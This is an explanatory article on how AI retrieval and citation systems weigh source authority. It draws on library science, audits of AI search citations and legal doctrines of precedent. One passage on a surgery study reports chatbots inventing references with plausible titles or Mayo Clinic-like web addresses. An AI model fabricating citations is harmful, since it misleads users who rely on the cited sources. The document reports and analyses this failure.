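# How AI systems should rank sources when they retrieve and cite

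## What it means for one source to outrank another

One source outranks another when it should prevail where the two disagree, or should be the one cited where they agree. Judges and librarians have long had to rank documents this way, and an AI system that searches for documents and cites them in its answers has to do it in a few seconds. The ranking can rest on who issued a document or on how its writers found out what they report. Much retrieval software instead starts from how closely a document's words match the question.

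### From question to cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question, and a language model writes the answer from them. The steps are much the same across products, though the details differ.

The system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. It runs these against an index and gets back a pool of candidate documents. The usual tool here is an embedding model, a neural network that converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *q* is the list for the query and *d* the list for a document, the system typically scores the document by the cosine of the angle between them:

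score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

It keeps the highest scorers. Many systems also count matching keywords.

A slower, more accurate model then reranks the candidates by scoring each one again together with the question. One consultant's guide, jxnl.co's *Authority in RAG Systems*, describes a pipeline in which the first stage returns 100 candidates, a reranker scores each of them, and the top few go to the language model. The system pastes these into the model's prompt beside the question. The model then writes an answer and cites its sources by attaching to a sentence a pointer to the passage that supports it. Researchers call this link between claim and document grounding.

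A designer can account for a source's standing in any of these steps. The designer can limit the search to a vetted collection, have the reranker add to the scores of official documents, or name each passage's publisher in the prompt and instruct the model to cite the official copy when it has a choice. Otherwise, standing has almost no effect. Both *q* and *d* in the formula come from text alone, so a health agency's advice and a copy of it on a spam site get the same score. (Some developers add a site's name to the text before embedding it, but the name gets no more weight than other words.) The consultant behind jxnl.co reports that embedding search has returned Reddit comments ahead of official documentation because a comment's phrasing was closer to the query. He also describes an outdated technical guide ranking above its replacement. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is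 what the formula would lead us to expect.

### Four kinds of source

Suppose the legislature has set the speed limit on a rural highway at 55 miles per hour, and a driver asks an AI system what the limit is. The system might retrieve four quite different documents.

The legislature's website, which holds the relevant section of the traffic code, is an official repository, meaning a collection kept by the body that issues the documents or is responsible for publishing them. A commercial publisher sells edited or annotated versions of primary documents, or its own reference works. Its edition of the code includes the same section, followed by notes on court decisions about it. A handbook chapter on defending speeding cases is secondary commentary, which explains or interprets primary documents. A driving school's blog post is an ordinary web page, and it may give the current limit of 55 or,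 if nobody has updated it since the law changed, the old limit of 60.

These labels describe a publisher's relationship to a text, not the text's quality. The blog post may be right, and the handbook may be far more useful than the statute to a driver who wants to contest a ticket. The categories also partly overlap, since a commercial publisher may well have issued the handbook, and a government site carries press releases alongside its statutes. A ".gov" address is therefore less informative about a text than it seems.

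### Relevance, authority, credibility and accuracy

People often confuse relevance, authority, credibility and accuracy when they discuss sources. Relevance is how well a document fits a question. Source authority is the standing a source has on that question before anyone reads its text. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, use the term similarly, for a property of the publisher that doesn't depend on what a particular document contains. Credibility is how believable a reader or rating body judges a source to be. Rieh (2009), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, stresses that credibility is a perception held by the person judging, and that its two main ingredients are trustworthiness and expertise. An honest friend with no medical training is trustworthy but lacks expertise on a medical question. Accuracy is whether the claim is true.

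The opening example in *AuthorityBench*, which asks whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion, shows how these can differ. In *Water after meals*, Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, answers that water does not thin digestive fluids or cause problems with digestion, though people with heart, kidney or liver disease may need to limit how much they drink. Lifestyle publishers disagree. Rolling Out's *Why you should never drink water with meals* (2025) warns that the habit may sabotage digestion. Nutritionist Resource's *Do you drink water with your meals?* advises against it, claiming that water neutralises stomach acid and lets bacteria survive. A macrobiotic nutritionist also makes the dilution argument in a column on DNA India, a general news site whose standing as a news publisher does not guarantee that its health columns are reliable.

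All of these pages are relevant. The column matches the question's wording more closely, repeating "dilute the digestive juices" where the clinic wrote "thin body fluids". How credible each page seems will vary with the reader, and the dilution story is easy to believe, partly because a bit of it is true, though it is wrong to conclude that dilution causes harm. VERA Files' *Video about drinking water after eating needs context* cites a dietitian's explanation that water, and even food, briefly makes the stomach slightly less acidic, after which the body produces as much acid as it needs.

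Mayo Clinic clearly has more authority than a lifestyle site, but here that authority rests on expert judgement. The reference list in its *Does drinking water during or after a meal help or harm digestion?* opens with an internal medical review that the clinic itself labels expert opinion, followed by a nutrition guide. The reader is therefore relying on physicians with a reputation to lose, which is a good reason to prefer the page, but a weaker one than a controlled trial would give.

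Yao and colleagues tested how much the difference matters. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as medicine and current affairs, and used Bing to collect ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing well-linked and poorly linked sites. Five small open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then answered from all ten pages or from a few that the same model had picked. When the models picked pages by relevance, four of the five did worse than when they used all ten. Llama-3-8B, given only the page it had scored most relevant, was right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the models picked by web address alone, without seeing the question or the page, accuracy rose for all five, from 51–58% with all ten pages to 63–77%.

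A few things make that result look stronger than it is. Bing had already selected on-topic pages, so a filter that ignored the question could do little harm, and the deliberate mixture of sites provided differences in authority to filter on. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. But the relevance result is hard to dismiss. On contested questions, the page that best fits the query may have been written to promote the wrong answer.

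### Wilson's cognitive authority

The most careful account of the standing a reader can grant a source before reading it comes from Patrick Wilson (1927–2003), a philosopher who became a librarian and then dean of Berkeley's library school. *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) starts from the fact that people take most of what they know on someone else's word. Wilson called the standing of those they rely on cognitive authority, which he defined as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". The word "cognitive" separates it from administrative authority, the power to compel behaviour, which even the world's leading chemist does not have.

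In *Patrick Wilson*, an essay on Wilson's work, the information scientist Howard White explains that cognitive authority comes in degrees and holds within a sphere, which may be as wide as all of genetics or as narrow as Antiguan stamps. Unlike expertise, it also depends on other people. The last person on earth could still be an expert on survival but, with no one left to listen, would no longer be an authority on it. Because authority is limited to a sphere, a ranking should not rely on a fixed list of good websites. jxnl.co notes that a medical question may call for peer-reviewed papers, while the best answer to a coding question may be on a community forum such as Stack Overflow.

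Wilson also asked how people judge a text on a subject they don't know, since that is usually why they are consulting it. They can't check it directly, so they use indirect tests, and Rieh lists four from his book. Readers consider the author's reputation; the publisher, including any learned society or government agency that stands behind the work; the type of text, since people trust a standard dictionary without knowing who compiled it; and whether the content is plausible on its face. A retrieval system can often get the publisher from the web address and the type from the format. A language model applies the plausibility test, more or less, when a passage fits or clashes with what it learned in training, and the water example shows how far that test can mislead.

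A person may also trust someone because people they already trust do. Rieh calls this a central feature of cognitive authority. PageRank, the link-counting method from Google's early days, works similarly, scoring a page highly when other high-scoring pages link to it. Yao and colleagues use it to measure a site's authority, and they cite Wilson in support of treating authority as a relatively objective property of the source.

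That is an odd use of Wilson. *The Truth Is a Snare*, a short paper that reads him alongside the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, argues that on his definition no document has authority of its own. Readers grant it according to what Wilson called intellectual taste, so no source can settle a question for everyone. His definition seems to favour this reading, since it is about influence on somebody's thoughts. PageRank is then objective in the way an opinion poll is, because it measures fairly accurately what many people who run websites have chosen to endorse, but whoever builds the ranking still has to decide whose endorsements to count.

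Readers often leave that decision to the machine. Huvila's *In Web search we trust?* analysed 805 online remarks from 2011 in which people mentioned searching for something. About half showed little or no evaluation of the results, and 38% treated the act of searching as a reason to believe what it turned up. Posts containing phrases like "I searched on Google" are not a representative sample of searchers. Still, an AI answer requires even less of its reader than a page of links, because the system has already compared the sources out of sight.

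The system is in roughly the position of Wilson's librarians. He thought they mostly lacked the knowledge to judge a text themselves, but could know reputations, reviews and standard works well enough to serve as "authorities on authorities".

### Making a fact and reporting one

The sources discussed so far report facts they did not create. If the hospital's physicians are wrong that water is harmless, their claim doesn't change its effects. The traffic code is different, since the legislature made the speed limit 55 by enacting it.

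The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements (such as a doctor's diagnosis) are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives (such as a 55 mph speed limit) are reasons to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive binds because of its source, whatever its content. Many also follow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that it replaces competing reasons, where ordinary evidence would only outweigh them.

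The other way is through language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* adapts an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. But if a list and the cart differ, the shopper has to change the cart, while the detective has to change his list. A statute works like the shopper's list and a medical study like the detective's. The entry adds that words make something so only when the right person utters them, so a passer-by who declares a ship named has not named it. Likewise, a blogger who announces a limit of 60 has not set one.

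Courts rank legal sources largely by who issued them and with what power, so a statute outranks a blog. Medicine's evidence hierarchy ranks sources by how often their methods err. A systematic review outranks a case report because gathering and assessing all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure leads to fewer errors than describing a single patient.

A single numerical weight for each source cannot represent both legal authority and strength of evidence. Suppose a system gives a statute weight *S* and each blog weight *b*, then adds up the weights on each side. The blogs outweigh the statute once there are more than *S/b* of them. Something like this is right in medicine, where enough careful, independent observations should overturn even a respected review, but no number of blogs should change the speed limit. Making *S* infinite does not help, because legislators also assert things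 they have no power to make true. If the preamble to the traffic code states that lower limits save lives, a systematic review of crash studies outranks it on that point. The review has no weight on what the limit is, so the ranking of the two documents depends on the question.

Some theorists reject the distinction between practical and theoretical authority because they think the idea of practical authority is incoherent. They treat governments as theoretical authorities about duties that people already have, which makes a statute a kind of evidence too. But they disagree about whether people ought to obey the law, so a driver who only wants to know what speed limit the legislature set still has to look at the text it enacted.

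Documents often establish some facts and only report others, which makes them harder for a retrieval system to rank. When a drug regulator publishes an approval notice, the drug is approved because the regulator decided to approve it, and no later study can change the fact that it was approved that day. The side-effect rates in the same notice are reported findings, which a larger trial may correct. A single authority score for the page can't reflect this difference.

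## What AI search tools cite

The companies that run AI search tools disclose little about how their systems choose sources, so researchers audit them from outside. They submit a large set of questions, record the links returned, and rate the linked sites. In audits that counted them, sites known for disinformation or conspiracy theories have usually made up less than 3% of citations. Many more citations go to sites of middling reputation, such as Wikipedia, YouTube and commercial health portals. Findings differ on whether AI tools cite better sites than ordinary search does.

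### How auditors rate a site

Four of the audits use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which scores media outlets on factual reporting and political leaning. The factual score is a weighted average of failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%), according to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026).

MBFC covers about 9,200 sources, most of them news outlets, and auditors generally leave out any site it hasn't rated. This removes most of the data, since Aral and colleagues found ratings for only 20.8% of the sites in ordinary Google results and 18.7% of those that Google's AI summaries cited. MBFC also gives each source one rating regardless of the question, so a newspaper's election coverage and health column get the same score. This ignores Wilson's point that a source has authority only on certain subjects.

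### AI search against ordinary search

Aral and colleagues ran the audit with the widest reach. They took 11,372 English-language queries from public collections, most of them real searches or questions people had posted online, and ran them on Google as if from seven countries in late 2024 and as if from 243 in 2025. They describe this as 24,000 queries. Counting each query once per country and year gives about 2.8 million results (11,372 × 250).

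Aral and colleagues compared Google's ordinary links with those in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results. The AI Overviews linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. This is the most widely applicable evidence that AI search cites worse sources, but it is hard to interpret. Media Bias/Fact Check sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility, and Aral and colleagues counted medium as low. The medium tier is for outlets with an uneven factual record or too little transparency, while the low tier is where conspiracy theories and pseudoscience belong. Also, with 2.8 million results, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

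They also found that some AI answers cite nothing. In 2024 Google showed an AI Overview for about 1% of Covid queries, and in 2025 for 66%. Only half of the AI answers about Covid came with references, against 92% on other subjects. (There were only 74 Covid queries, though Aral and colleagues repeated them in every country.)

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. Most queries came from topics trending in the US on Google or X between 16 July and 10 August 2025, or were related questions that Google suggested. The researchers added 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the ordinary engines returned 10.3. xAI's Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Google's Gemini cited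 none in 38%.

To compare credibility, Zhang and colleagues took MBFC's factual score, which runs from −1 (most factual) to 10 (least factual), and converted it so that higher is better:

converted score = 10 − 20 × (MBFC score + 1) / 11

The result runs from −10 to 10. These are the averages for each engine, with the share of its sites that had an MBFC rating:

| Engine | Mean credibility | Sites with a rating |
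|---|---|---|
| Bing (ordinary) | 4.38 | 9% |
| Google AI Mode | 3.23 | 17% |
| Grok 3 | 3.17 | 17% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 2.95 | 17% |
| Copilot in Bing | 2.79 | 16% |
| Google (ordinary) | 2.54 | 18% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant) | 2.48 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.16 | 20% |

Four of the six AI engines did better than Google, and none did better than Bing. A few websites explain much of this. Wikipedia scores −0.9 on the converted scale and makes up about a third of the rated citations, so an engine's average depends heavily on how often it cites Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations, and Gemini came last. Bing's lead comes largely from links to cambridge.org, which scores 8.3, and to its own site, bing.com, which scores 6.3. Linking to its own pages doesn't show good judgement about sources. Zhang and colleagues report that bing.com makes up 28% of Bing's citations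 and cambridge.org 9%. If those are shares of the rated citations, leaving out bing.com would lower Bing's mean to about 3.6, and leaving out both sites would lower it to about 3.0, roughly level with Perplexity.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources in ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers for 11,500 queries run on 7 and 8 December 2025. The queries included 5,000 real searches, along with shopping questions, debate topics and requests for local services. The three systems used mostly different sources. Their average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini.

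For these queries, Grossman and colleagues compared kinds of site instead of credibility scores. AI Overviews and Gemini were both less likely than ordinary Google to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite sites that Google owns, especially YouTube. They also cited popular sites less often. The top ordinary result came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for Gemini's first source.

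Publishers' own decisions account for some of the difference. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that appeared repeatedly in Google's results and in AI Overviews, including *Nature*, Reuters, the BBC and ScienceDirect. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, which publishers can do to stop Google from using their pages to train Gemini or support its answers. Better ranking wouldn't lead Gemini to cite these publishers, because it isn't allowed to use their pages.

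Grossman and colleagues used MBFC ratings only for a separate set of questions about American politicians, in the form "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" About half the sources had a rating. Sites with medium or low credibility made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Low-credibility sites alone made up 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%, respectively.

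### Chat assistants and false claims

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025, published at EACL 2026), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested assistants on subjects where bad sources are plentiful. They collected 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They paraphrased the claims so that a search would be less likely to return the articles they came from.

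In the second half of 2025, the researchers put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in six wordings, using the products' public websites with web search turned on. In three wordings, the user was a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim. In the other three, the user believed the claim and wanted confirmation. This gave 600 conversations per assistant.

They added their own rules to MBFC's ratings, treating government sites, research publications and fact-checkers as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as not credible. They excluded sites without a rating. Perplexity had the highest share of credible citations, at 86.3%, followed by Qwen Chat (80.0%), GPT-4o (75.2%) and GPT-5 (71.4%). Non-credible sites made up 0.7% of citations for Perplexity, 1.1% for Qwen Chat, 2.3% for GPT-4o and 2.0% for GPT-5. The remaining citations were to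 sites rated in between.

GPT-4o's share of citations to non-credible sites was highest on the war in Ukraine, at 4.55%. In answers about the war, the four assistants together cited disinformation sites around 130 times, and about three quarters of these citations led to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The user's attitude seemed to matter less than the subject. GPT-4o's non-credible share was 1.8% for fact-checkers and 2.7% for believers, and the margins of error overlap.

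These credible shares are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Every claim in the test had a published fact check, and fact-checking sites received 35% of Perplexity's citations and about a quarter of GPT-5's. Questions about a mortgage or a rash usually have no published fact check to cite. The study also didn't include an ordinary search engine for comparison, so it can't show whether the assistants did better or worse than one.

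GPT-5 can switch automatically into a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, and it did so in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its citations were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Thinking may not explain the difference, because GPT-5 may have switched modes more often on claims for which good sources were easier to find.

### Health questions

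MBFC mostly covers news, so health auditors tend to rate sites themselves. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care through Google on 8 and 9 April 2025 and sorted the 144 most frequently linked sites by hand. They rated government bodies, hospitals, medical associations and peer-reviewed journals as high credibility, commercial health media, non-profits and Wikipedia as medium, and online shops and social media as low.

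Low-credibility sites made up 17% of the links in AI Overviews, compared with 35% in Google's ordinary search results and 9% in featured snippets, the boxes in which Google quotes a single page. Low- and medium-credibility sites together still supplied nearly half the links in both AI Overviews and snippets.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but not displayed, hidden in the code of its results pages. These often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content, and they agreed with the featured snippet on the same page only 31% of the time, compared with 67% for displayed Overviews. Google seems to screen out some of its worst answers after generating them. Audits that record only what users see therefore measure the whole product, including this filter, and can't show how well the underlying system picks sources.

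In *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (2026), Deda reports a study of 50,807 German-language health queries run from Berlin in December 2025. She works for SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm that sells software for tracking which pages AI answers cite, so the firm benefits if readers find those choices surprising. YouTube was the most-cited site, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%). The public broadcaster NDR had 3.04%, and MSD Manuals, the drug company Merck's medical reference, had 2.08%. Deda writes that AI Overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as netdoktor.de, a large consumer health portal, but her counts give about 2.7.

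YouTube is a platform, so the 4.43% combines hospital lectures with whatever else people upload. Of the 25 videos that AI Overviews cited most, 24 came from medical channels, such as those of hospitals and clinics. That is fairly reassuring, but those 25 are less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the rest may be worse. Deda notes that YouTube ranked only eleventh in ordinary results. But her count of ordinary results leaves out the special boxes where Google often shows YouTube videos, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

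Her other main finding is that only 34% of citations went to more reliable sources, with German government institutions receiving just 0.39%. The 0.39% figure is misleading. The site gesundheitsinformation.de, which she calls the government's official health portal, received 6.4% of citations to the ten most-cited sites. Based on her other figures, that is about 1.3% of all citations, or three times the share she reports for all German government institutions. She presumably counted the portal in another category, such as "trusted health information providers".

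Three studies looked at what chatbots cite on medical questions, and the one with the worst results also has the oldest data. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot in Japanese whether each of 30 dietary supplements works against each of six conditions, such as cancer and constipation. They repeated the questions in three response modes and classed 72.7% of the 3,081 links they got as unverified. Most of the unverified links led to blogs and other unregulated medical sites. The paper came out in October 2025, but the answers date from July to September 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat, so they are weak evidence about Copilot today. The study's definition of "verified" is also lenient, since it includes Wikipedia, news sites and the websites of food and drug manufacturers, which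 are questionable authorities on whether their own products work.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, asked nine chatbots six questions about general surgery on 20 August 2025, with and without a request for references. All three are clinicians, and they scored the quality of the sources from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 scored lowest, with 2.39, and ChatGPT-5 Think, the same product in its reasoning mode, scored highest, with 4.49. (The abstract lists Perplexity Research as first with 4.08, but four chatbots scored higher in the paper's results.) Health portals, news sites and blogs made up 54% of the references from ChatGPT-5, which cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers and gave no references unless asked. In reasoning mode, 47% of its references were journal articles.

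This supports what Vykopal and colleagues saw in GPT-5's thinking mode. Sidhu and colleagues asked very few questions, but they chose the mode themselves, so GPT-5 could not have used reasoning only on easy questions. An audit that reports what "ChatGPT" cites without giving the mode may therefore be averaging two systems that cite quite differently.

The same study shows why the quality of a source isn't enough. Grok 3 averaged 4.28, one of the better scores, but a third of its references were fabricated or irrelevant. Some chatbots invented articles with plausible titles or with web addresses that appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic.

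The newest model in any of these audits is ChatGPT-5.6 Luna. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o 61 questions in December 2024 and asked Luna the same questions on 8 August 2026. They asked for references after each answer. The share of high-quality sources, such as clinical guidelines, government agencies and peer-reviewed papers, rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share of sources that fully supported the claims they accompanied rose less, from 80.1% to 86.4%. Fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57 out of 61, which could be chance.

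The two urologists knew which year each answer came from, which may have influenced their ratings. Testicular cancer also has established professional guidelines to cite, unlike most dietary supplements. But a rise of nearly 20 points suggests that audits of models from 2024 and 2025 may underrate the sources that current models choose, at least in well-documented areas of medicine.

### Why the audits disagree

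The right kind of source depends on the question. Over a quarter of the queries in the audit by Zhang and colleagues were about arts and entertainment, and 17% were about sport. A government site is seldom the best source on a celebrity's wedding. The average credibility of an engine's citations on such queries is almost no guide to what it would cite on drug interactions.

Auditors also rate the same kinds of site differently. MBFC gives Wikipedia a middling score, Hu and colleagues put it in their medium tier, and Liu and colleagues counted it as verified. Deda counted online pharmacies among the more reliable sources, while Hu and colleagues put health-related online shops in their lowest tier.

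MBFC's limited coverage may explain the biggest disagreement between the audits. AI Overviews did worse than ordinary search in the audit by Aral and colleagues but much better in the one by Hu and colleagues. Ordinary results for pregnancy questions contained many links to shops and social media, which MBFC largely doesn't cover, and Vykopal and colleagues had to add their own rule for social media. If AI Overviews improve on ordinary search mainly by leaving out shops and forums, an audit that relies on MBFC will miss most of the improvement. This is only a guess, since nobody has rated the same links by both methods.

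Studies conflict even on popularity, which can be measured without judging quality. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 busiest sites more often than ordinary results did, while Grossman and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams used different queries and popularity lists. The gap Grossman's team found was small across all links (1.3 percentage points) but much larger among the top-ranked ones.

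An audit's results also depend on whether it counts citations or conversations. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, non-credible sites made up 2% of GPT-5's citations. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, however, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. For Perplexity, which cited an average of six sources, 3.5% of conversations did. A person who reads one answer may care more about the share of conversations. Most auditors also rate whole sites, although a system cites individual pages, and a single rating for a site like YouTube can hide large differences between its pages.

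AI tools cite different sources from one run to the next. When Grossman and colleagues submitted the same 100 queries twice, the two sets of sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. This variation should mostly average out over thousands of queries, but it may not over six questions about surgery.

### Whether a weak source makes the answer wrong

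None of the audits tested whether weak sources cause wrong answers. That would require keeping the question and the model the same, changing the sources, and seeing whether the answer changes. The experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which small models did better once pages were filtered by web address, came close. The audits record what products cite in normal use, where the hardest questions may also have the worst sources.

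Vykopal and colleagues traced claims to sources most thoroughly. They split each answer into single factual claims and, for each claim, retrieved the five most relevant passages from the pages the assistant had cited. They then used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether the passages supported the claim. The share of claims with support ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity, and fewer than 1.5% of claims had support from a non-credible source. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sources, but in the answers where it did, they supported around 60% of the factual claims. An assistant can therefore base most of an answer on non-credible sources, though the answer may still be true, because propaganda sites also print true statements.

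Liu and colleagues found that Copilot was right only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the mode. Two physicians had judged that just three of the 180 pairings of supplement and condition had good evidence of an effect, but Copilot called between 29% and 48% of them effective. Links to unregulated medical sites were most common for constipation and obesity, at about 69% of citations, and Copilot's accuracy on those conditions was 19% and 26%, respectively. On cancer, where such links were significantly rarer, it was right 49% of the time. These results are consistent with weak sources causing the errors, but accuracy on high blood pressure was only 24%, even though those answers also relied significantly less on unregulated sites. Supplement marketing could also explain the pattern, by making some subjects both harder to answer and harder to find good links for.

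The testicular cancer study suggests the opposite. Four of ChatGPT-5.6 Luna's answers were misleading even though nearly all its sources were good. One of these answers gave radiotherapy a broader role than current guidelines do. Weak sources probably don't explain these errors. Ekenci and Altan also asked for references only after the model had answered, so it may not have based its answers on the sources it listed.

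The clearest example of a bad source producing a wrong answer comes from Grossman and colleagues. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they ran the trending query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" and got an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that Paul had won.

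## How law ranks its sources, and how legal AI tools apply the ranking

Law has unusually explicit rules for deciding which document prevails when two conflict, based on who issued each one, when, and for which courts. AI research tools for lawyers search curated databases of statutes and cases, so they avoid most of the spam and satire that mislead general search engines. In the most careful test of such tools, run in 2024, each one still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to at least a sixth of the questions. Some of those answers relied on overruled decisions.

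### Higher, later and more specific law

In the earlier highway example, the legislature has set a limit of 55. The constitution ranks above the traffic code, so a court can strike down a section of the code that violates it. Regulations, which government agencies issue under powers that a statute gives them, rank below the code. If the code lets the transport department lower limits near roadworks but not raise them, the department can set a limit of 40 there but not 80. Courts interpret all these texts, and in some countries their decisions are also a source of law.

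The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) explained this order as a chain of permissions. Each norm is valid because a higher one authorised somebody to make it, so the roadworks limit depends on the traffic code, which depends on the constitution. The chain ends at a basic norm that lawyers presuppose. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) distinguished primary rules, which tell people what to do, from secondary rules, which are about other rules. For example, a rule of change sets out how to make or repeal a law, and a rule of recognition sets out what counts as law.

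Both accounts matter for retrieval, as de Martim argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026). A provision becomes law through an official act, such as enactment, and stops being law through another, such as repeal. Neither act has to change the provision's wording, so a repealed section can still match a question perfectly.

Three rules settle most conflicts between legal texts. Higher law prevails over lower law, later law over earlier law, and more specific law over more general law. Applying them takes judgment. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a later law prevails only if the two laws cover the same ground, and that a consumer protection act displaces general trade law only if the buyer counts as a consumer, which depends on the facts. The rules can also conflict with each other. If a legislature passes a general statute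 after a specific one, the later-law rule favours the general statute and the specificity rule favours the specific one. Courts usually keep the specific statute, reasoning that the legislature would have mentioned it if it had meant to repeal it.

Courts generally apply the version of a law that was in force when the events happened, which is not always the newest. The driving school's outdated blog post, which gives the old limit of 60, is therefore correct for a driver whom the police stopped before the change. A retriever that simply favours recent documents would get such questions wrong. An amending statute typically contains only the new wording, so a system has to apply each amendment in turn to reconstruct the law on a past date.

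### Binding and persuasive authority

A court must follow binding authority on the question before it and may consider persuasive authority. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, decisions of higher courts bind the courts below them, a doctrine known as *stare decisis*. A California Supreme Court decision on California law binds every trial court in the state, but a judge applying Nevada law may find it helpful or ignore it. A retrieval system therefore has to identify which court the user's question concerns, because it can't store "binding" as a property of a document.

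The details also vary between common-law countries. Linna and Linna list questions that a system would have to settle for each country, such as whether appeal courts bind all the trial courts below them, whether the supreme court must follow its own past decisions, and how the highest state and federal courts relate.

Continental systems, such as those of France and Finland, have no formal rule that a single decision binds later courts. A judge starts with the wording of the statute and reads it in light of the legislature's purpose, which may mean consulting the government's bill. If parliament changed the bill before passing it, the committee report explaining the change supersedes the government's reasoning. A consistent line of decisions from superior courts, known as *jurisprudence constante*, is still highly persuasive. A retrieval system for Finnish law should therefore include cases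 but rank them below the statute, and rank a consistent line of decisions above a single one.

Even in a common-law system, the only binding part of a decision is the rule that decided the case, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*. Remarks made in passing, called *obiter dicta*, don't bind. Two passages on the same page of a judgment can therefore differ in authority, and courts don't label which is which.

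The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought the division into binding and persuasive authority was too crude. In *Authority and Authorities*, Schauer (2008) discussed disputes over whether American judges should cite foreign law, unpublished opinions or even Wikipedia, and argued that "persuasive authority" is close to a contradiction in terms. A judge who follows a foreign court because its reasoning convinces her is relying on the reasoning, which would be just as good if she had read it in a student's essay. If she follows the court because of which court it is, she is treating it as an authority, whether or not it persuades her. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, describes following precedent in the same way.

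Schauer sorted sources into those a court must use, may use, and may not use. These categories suit a retrieval system better than a single score. A system should remove forbidden sources before it ranks anything, since a low weight doesn't guarantee that they stay out of the answer. It should include mandatory sources even if a commentary explains the point better. It should rank only the optional sources by relevance and clarity.

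### A formal definition of a binding precedent

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) formalize the rules of precedent in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* to provide a basis for checking software that predicts case outcomes. Their model of a legal system has a set of courts and two relations between them, "is higher than" and "binds". They need both relations because some courts bind themselves and others don't. In their simplified version of the English civil courts, the Supreme Court binds every court below it but not itself. The Court of Appeal and the High Court bind themselves and the courts below them, and the county courts bind no courts.

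An earlier case is then a binding precedent for a new one if it meets four conditions:

- It is relevant to the new case, and a court decided it before the new case.
- The court that decided it has binding authority over the court that is deciding the new case.
- No later case has validly overruled it.
- It is not a *per incuriam* decision of the same court that is deciding the new case.

A decision is *per incuriam* if the court went against a binding precedent without the power to do so. In this model, a court may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions but not those of a higher court. If the remaining precedents still conflict, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails.

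The worked example has six earlier cases, all relevant to a new case before the High Court. Plaintiffs won cases 1, 2, 4 and 6, and defendants won cases 3 and 5. Cases 5 and 6 drop out because county courts decided them. Case 1 drops out because the Supreme Court overruled it in case 3. Case 4 drops out because it went against case 3 without the power to do so. That leaves case 2 for the plaintiff and case 3 for the defendant. A higher court decided case 3, so the defendant must win. A system that counted the retrieved cases for each side would have favoured the plaintiff by four to two.

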